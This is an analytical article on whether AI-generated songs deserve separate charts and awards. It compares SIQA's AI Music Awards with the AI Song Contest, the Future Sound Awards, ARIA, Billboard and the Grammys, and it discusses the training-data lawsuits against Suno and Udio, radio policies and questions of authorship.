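Separate prizes are a reasonable way to recognise the people who make AI songs, provided the organisers are clear about what those people did. Separate charts are only a partial solution, because SIQA can't remove AI songs from other organisations' charts. Other charts and awards are therefore writing their own rules. These rules differ on songs like Xania Monet's, which have human-written lyrics and an AI-generated voice.

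### Were SIQA's awards the first?

The AI Song Contest is six years older. The Dutch broadcaster VPRO launched it in 2020 as a kind of Eurovision for songs made with AI, and an Australian team called Uncanny Valley won the first edition with "Beautiful the World". The entrants were mostly teams of musicians and researchers, since nobody could yet get a finished song from a program like Suno.

The Future Sound Awards were closer to what SIQA does. Fanvue, a subscription platform for online creators, launched them in 2025. The organisers called them "the first global, mainstream awards, for AI Music" (MusicRadar, *And the award for best AI song of the year goes to…*). Scott Templeman, a producer from Washington DC who records as Sword For Hire, won $7,000 for an R&B ballad (MusicRadar, *I wanted a song Whitney Houston would be proud to sing*).

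| | AI Song Contest | Future Sound Awards | AI Music Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First held | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Organiser | VPRO | Fanvue | SIQA |
| Who decides | A jury and the public | Judges, plus the number of listens | Artists in SIQA's registry |
| Prizes | One winner | Three winners sharing $10,000 | 25 competitive awards and one honorary |

Richwine and Ross correctly call SIQA's event the first AI Music Awards ceremony "in the US". It was not the first in the world, but it was probably the first with a full set of genre categories and a vote by other AI musicians.

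SIQA's claim to the first AI music charts needs a similar qualification. The Future Sound Awards ranked songs by listens on a SoundCloud chart about six months before SIQA's charts began, but only songs entered in the contest could appear on it.

SIQA's peer vote is an improvement on the Future Sound Awards' judging. One of the awards' judges was the founder of TwoShot, an AI music company that supplied tools for making the entries and checked the entries for copyrighted material. Another judge, Fanvue's head of AI, particularly liked songs where it was "almost impossible to tell if AI was used". SIQA wants nearly the opposite, since its labels are meant to tell people whether AI was used.

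### What do other charts and awards allow?

**Australia's charts** have some of the clearest rules. They follow principles that IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, announced on 30 July. Under these principles, a recording made with generative AI qualifies for an official chart only if the AI service is "properly authorised and lawful", the recording is "substantially human made" and there are no concerns about manipulated streams. IFPI (2026) is applying the principles to the charts it manages directly, which cover 28 markets, and is working with its national groups on 24 more countries. Neither list includes the US or the UK.

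ARIA's chart code (ARIA, 2026) excludes recordings in which AI generates "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". According to ARIA's FAQ, a song is ineligible if AI performs the lead vocal or a key instrumental part, but AI backing vocals behind a human singer, AI mastering and AI drum machines are allowed.

ARIA relies on declarations, as SIQA does, but it also explains how it handles one that looks wrong. If someone raises a credible concern, ARIA asks the rights holder for evidence. An artist who disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee and then to the ARIA board. ARIA can remove a song from past charts, withdraw its gold or platinum certification and ask for a number-one award back. But it won't publish a list of excluded songs, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the rule consistently.

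Before the rule, a producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of ARIA's chart for Australian singles and peaked at number two, according to Fortune (2026). That recording is now ineligible if its lead vocal is AI-generated. The producer could replace the AI parts with human performances, but ARIA would treat the result as a new recording with no chart history.

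ARIA's reasons are not entirely consistent. The first purpose listed in its chart code is to "accurately report on music consumption", and leaving out a song that people are playing makes the report less accurate. ARIA answers in the FAQ that its charts record consumption of human music. It also writes there that a chart position "has never been an endorsement", which weakens its other argument, that it doesn't want to celebrate AI-generated music. A chart of human music is still reasonable to publish, as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete list of what Australians listen to.

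**Billboard** has taken a looser approach. It uses Deezer's detector to identify AI-generated songs on its charts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, but it doesn't necessarily remove them. RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) confirms that Billboard had no ban on such songs in late August.

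Billboard's rules could still change. Billboard sets chart eligibility together with its data supplier, Luminate, according to Luminate's *About the Charts*. In August Luminate said it had identified thousands of AI-generated items in its database, though customers couldn't see the labels yet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. Billboard could use those labels to exclude AI songs, but RouteNote points out that Luminate hasn't said the labels will automatically determine eligibility.

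**The Grammys** require human authorship. Martens, a lawyer at the firm Katten, quotes the rule the Recording Academy introduced for the 66th awards: "A work that contains no human authorship is not eligible in any Categories." A work with some AI material can compete if the human part is "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial) and relevant to the category. The human contribution must be to the music or lyrics for a songwriting award, and to the performance for a performance award.

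In February 2026, We Rave You's *Recording Academy addresses AI concerns in its new guidelines* (2026) described the test as requiring a "significant human creative contribution". That sounds stricter than "more than de minimis" and could affect borderline songs.

The poet's song from the registry example, with human lyrics and everything else by Suno, fares differently under each set of rules:

| Chart or award | Can the song compete? | Why |
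|---|---|---|
| ARIA charts | No | AI supplied the lead vocal and the instruments |
| ARIA Awards | No | A song barred from the charts is barred from the awards |
| Billboard charts | Yes | Billboard has no ban, and Monet has charted |
| Grammys, songwriting categories | Probably | A person wrote the lyrics |
| Grammys, performance categories | No | No person performed |
| SIQA's charts and awards | Yes, as AI-Assisted | A person filled one of the core creative roles |

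The Grammy result is the most interesting because the poet could in theory win a prize for writing the song, but nobody could win one for singing it. That split is a more accurate account of how the song was made than a single yes or no. The poet would still be unlikely to win, since the Recording Academy's voters are the musicians who have most to fear from AI.

The Recording Academy also helped announce the industry's voluntary AI labels in July, ARIA reported. The poet's song could be eligible for a Grammy despite its "AI-Generated" label, because the label doesn't depend on who wrote the words.

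### Is it fair to reward songs from programs trained on other people's music?

Suno trained its AI on a huge number of recordings, many of them copyrighted, and most of the musicians didn't agree to this. Critics therefore object that a prize for a Suno song rewards the use of other people's work without permission or payment.

The courts haven't settled whether the training was legal. The three major record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024, and by July 2026 the cases had gone in different directions:

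| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 and became a partner | Licensing deal |
| Universal | Still in court | Licensing deal |
| Sony | Still in court | No licensing deal |

Music Business Worldwide adds that the Danish and German collecting societies Koda and GEMA are also suing Suno, as is a group of independent artists who want to bring a class action.

Suno's main defence in the US is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. The labels can argue that Suno copied entire creative works for profit. Suno can argue that its model learns general patterns from them and produces new songs, which is a different purpose from selling the recordings.

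Two June 2025 rulings on AI training with books offer arguments to both sides in the music cases. In a case against Anthropic, a federal judge found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. This could matter for Suno because the labels later accused it of bypassing YouTube's protections to copy songs. In a case against Meta, another judge ruled for the company but warned that models that flood the market with competing works could often fail the fair use test. Deezer receives large numbers of AI songs, but they get few of its streams, so both sides in the music cases could cite its figures.

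Creators can reply that they bought a subscription to a widely available program and had no say in how it was trained. This is a fair defence of Telisha Jones but a weaker one of SIQA, which decides which songs deserve prizes and could require licensed tools. The ARIA Awards already require this. The Music quotes a message to ARIA's members that "unlicensed AI tools cannot be used" for submitted recordings.

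ARIA doesn't apply the same test to its charts, because licensing is still changing quickly. In ARIA's statement announcing the chart rules, its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, warned against a chart that "rewards unlicensed AI output". But ARIA would exclude a fully generated song even if every musician in the training data had been paid. A human singer could probably still chart with a few background strings from an unlicensed generator. The chart rule therefore mostly protects human performance and does less for the owners of the training data, though the code also allows ARIA to remove songs that break copyright law.

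SIQA would find a licensing test very hard to adopt. Suno was involved in nine in ten songs in SIQA's first report, and it has a deal with only one of the three major labels. A strict test could remove most of the songs from SIQA's charts.

The labels also have their own interests. Universal and Sony are suing Suno, and both helped propose the chart principles that IFPI adopted. A rule that AI services must be "authorised" pressures them to sign deals with the labels. The rule favours the labels, but that doesn't make it wrong, since musicians also benefit if the labels share the money.

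### Do AI artists take work and attention from musicians?

In a September 2025 video, the singer Kehlani objected that Xania Monet, an AI R&B artist, had signed a multimillion-dollar contract while the person behind it did none of the work. Kehlani contrasted this with the years human artists spend training and making sacrifices. Kehlani also questioned whether people should celebrate an AI artist's success on charts built for living performers, according to Barrett Media (2025).

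"None of the work" goes too far, because Jones writes the lyrics, but she doesn't do the singing or playing, which take most singers years to learn. SIQA's charts deal with the second complaint by giving AI artists somewhere else to compete. They don't help with the first, since a record company that spends up to $3 million on Monet has less to spend on other singers.

The nominees argue that AI makes up for musical skills they lack. This is a good argument for people with little money, because if a poet can't afford a conventional recording, no singer or producer loses a job when the poet uses Suno instead. The case is even stronger for Ava Bently, who lost her singing voice after surgery.

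The argument gets weaker as an AI artist becomes more successful. An act with a large record contract can afford to hire a singer, so using a generated voice becomes a choice. KEYT quoted Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, as saying that "AI doesn't replace the artist". That may be true of Jones's first songs, which might not exist without Suno, but it is harder to defend for songs made after the Hallwood deal.

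Competition for listeners is a separate problem, because even an AI song that put nobody out of work can take someone's place on a chart. The "Like a Prayer" cover held one of the 20 places in its chart for 16 weeks, and each week that place would otherwise have gone to another Australian recording. For now, people listen to AI songs so little that the average musician probably loses few streams to them, but a musician who just misses the top 20 could lose quite a lot.

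### Should radio stations play AI singers?

Murphy's complaint that iHeartRadio removed Monet fits the broadcaster's stated policy. In November 2025, the month Monet reached a Billboard radio chart, iHeart's head of programming, Tom Poleman, told staff that its stations would be "guaranteed human". They would not use AI-generated presenters or play music with "synthetic vocalists pretending to be human". Monet's songs clearly fall under this policy, though iHeart doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed that it dropped her for this reason.

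Jones has explained on national television how she makes Monet's songs, so Murphy could argue that Monet isn't pretending. But someone who hears Monet on the radio between two human singers doesn't hear that explanation. A station could solve this by announcing that the voice is AI, a milder measure than a ban. But iHeart evidently wants to promise listeners that every singer is real, which it couldn't do if it played AI singers, even with announcements.

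Poleman cited research in which 90% of consumers wanted their media to come from real people. Other surveys are less one-sided. In July 2026, Luminate found that 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% were more interested, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). Neither survey shows whether people would turn off a song they already liked if they learned it was made with AI.

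A large broadcaster's policy also affects the charts. Billboard's airplay charts count what stations broadcast, so an AI artist that iHeart won't play is much less likely to reach them, even though Billboard has no ban. ARIA's Herd has called on everyone who decides what Australians hear, "particularly radio", to adopt similar rules.

### Who is the author of an AI song?

Awards normally honour a person for their work, but SIQA's Artist of the Year was Xania Monet, a fictional singer whose lyrics Jones wrote and whose voice Suno generated. It is therefore hard to tell whether the voters were honouring Jones's lyrics, her choice of recordings, the generated voice or the character as a whole.

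Shamielle Alston, who founded another awards organisation for emerging musicians, suggests that awards judge human creative direction. In Hypebot's *What Should Music Awards Recognize in the Age of AI?* (2026), Alston contrasts a person who accepts an AI program's first result with one who rewrites the lyrics, rejects dozens of versions and edits the rest. Alston thinks judges should ask who made the decisions and who can explain why the song sounds as it does, and argues that a polished recording becomes weaker evidence of a person's contribution as programs improve.

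This is a good standard, but it needs judges who look at how each song was made, and SIQA's voters don't seem to get that information. Unlike SIQA, which puts AI music in a separate competition, Alston's own awards will accept human-directed AI work alongside other music. Alston doesn't want them to become known as AI music awards.

Barrett Media's defence of Jones unintentionally illustrates the problem. The article, by the radio columnist Ken Johnson, praises her as the true author of Monet's songs, then ends by disclosing that ChatGPT wrote it. Johnson presumably chose the subject and approved the text, as Jones does with a recording. But Jones also writes the words, so she has a better claim to her songs than Johnson has to the column.

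SIQA could avoid much of the difficulty by giving each award to a named person for a specific job. An award to Telisha Jones for best lyrics in an AI song, for example, would be clear, and even many critics could accept it. SIQA could also give awards for editing, directing a generated voice or performing live.

### Would separation work?

The argument for separating AI music is that human artists get their charts back and AI creators get recognition they wouldn't receive elsewhere. SIQA can provide only the recognition. Its charts don't stop an AI song from appearing on Billboard's, and Monet has been on both. Only the owners of human charts can exclude AI songs from them, as ARIA has done, and they can do that whether or not SIQA exists.

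Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* sets out the options of banning AI songs, giving them their own charts or labelling them clearly. Labelling is the easiest to reverse and keeps the chart complete, but it wouldn't satisfy someone like Kehlani, who objects to AI artists being on the chart at all.

AI is a way of making music in existing genres rather than a genre of its own, as SIQA's awards for AI country, AI gospel and AI hip-hop show. Separate AI charts therefore can't be justified in the same way as country charts, although some presenters at SIQA's ceremony argued that AI music is a new genre.

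Categories based on how something is made can still be useful. The Oscars have had a separate award for animated features since the 2002 ceremony, and animated films can also compete for Best Picture. Oscar rules require an animated feature to have animation in at least 75% of its running time, which is much easier to measure than how much of a song AI made.

ARIA's line is easier to check than SIQA's. An artist can show that a person sang the lead vocal by supplying the original recording, and a detector may catch an obvious fake. SIQA's line between AI-Assisted and Fully AI-Generated can depend on who wrote the lyrics, which no detector can determine from the audio. Steve Canfield, a former composer, argues in Hypebot's article on the chart rules that the industry's labels leave out lyrics and composition for this reason.

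But Canfield also points out that charts can't fully avoid the question. When IFPI Sweden excluded Jacub's hit in January, the team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had led the process. That is a serious argument under a rule as vague as "substantially human made". ARIA's rule is firmer because it excludes any song with a generated lead vocal, however good the writing is.

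Even ARIA's rule has some odd results. ARIA allows an AI tool to change a singer's voice, for example to translate a song, if the tool works from a real performance. If Imogen Heap sang a song and a program converted the recording into her cloned voice, ARIA would probably accept it. If the same clone sang from typed lyrics, ARIA would exclude the song, though listeners might hear no difference. SIQA would call both songs Hybrids.

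Separation also affects artists' incentives to disclose their use of AI. Creators lose nothing by admitting to AI on SIQA's charts, but in Australia an artist who admits to an AI lead vocal loses any chance of a chart place or an ARIA Award. Artists with a hit have the most to lose, and few of them would swap a place in the national top 20 for one on SIQA's chart. ARIA's penalties and appeals therefore matter more than the declaration itself.

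The distinction between AI music and other music will probably get harder to maintain as more musicians use AI for part of their work. SIQA accepts songs in which AI fills only one creative role, such as the arrangement. If most pop producers start using it that way, they could all enter SIQA's charts, which would then look much like any other pop chart. SIQA would have to set a minimum amount of AI use, and creators who now emphasise how much of the work they did themselves would have to prove they had used enough AI to qualify.
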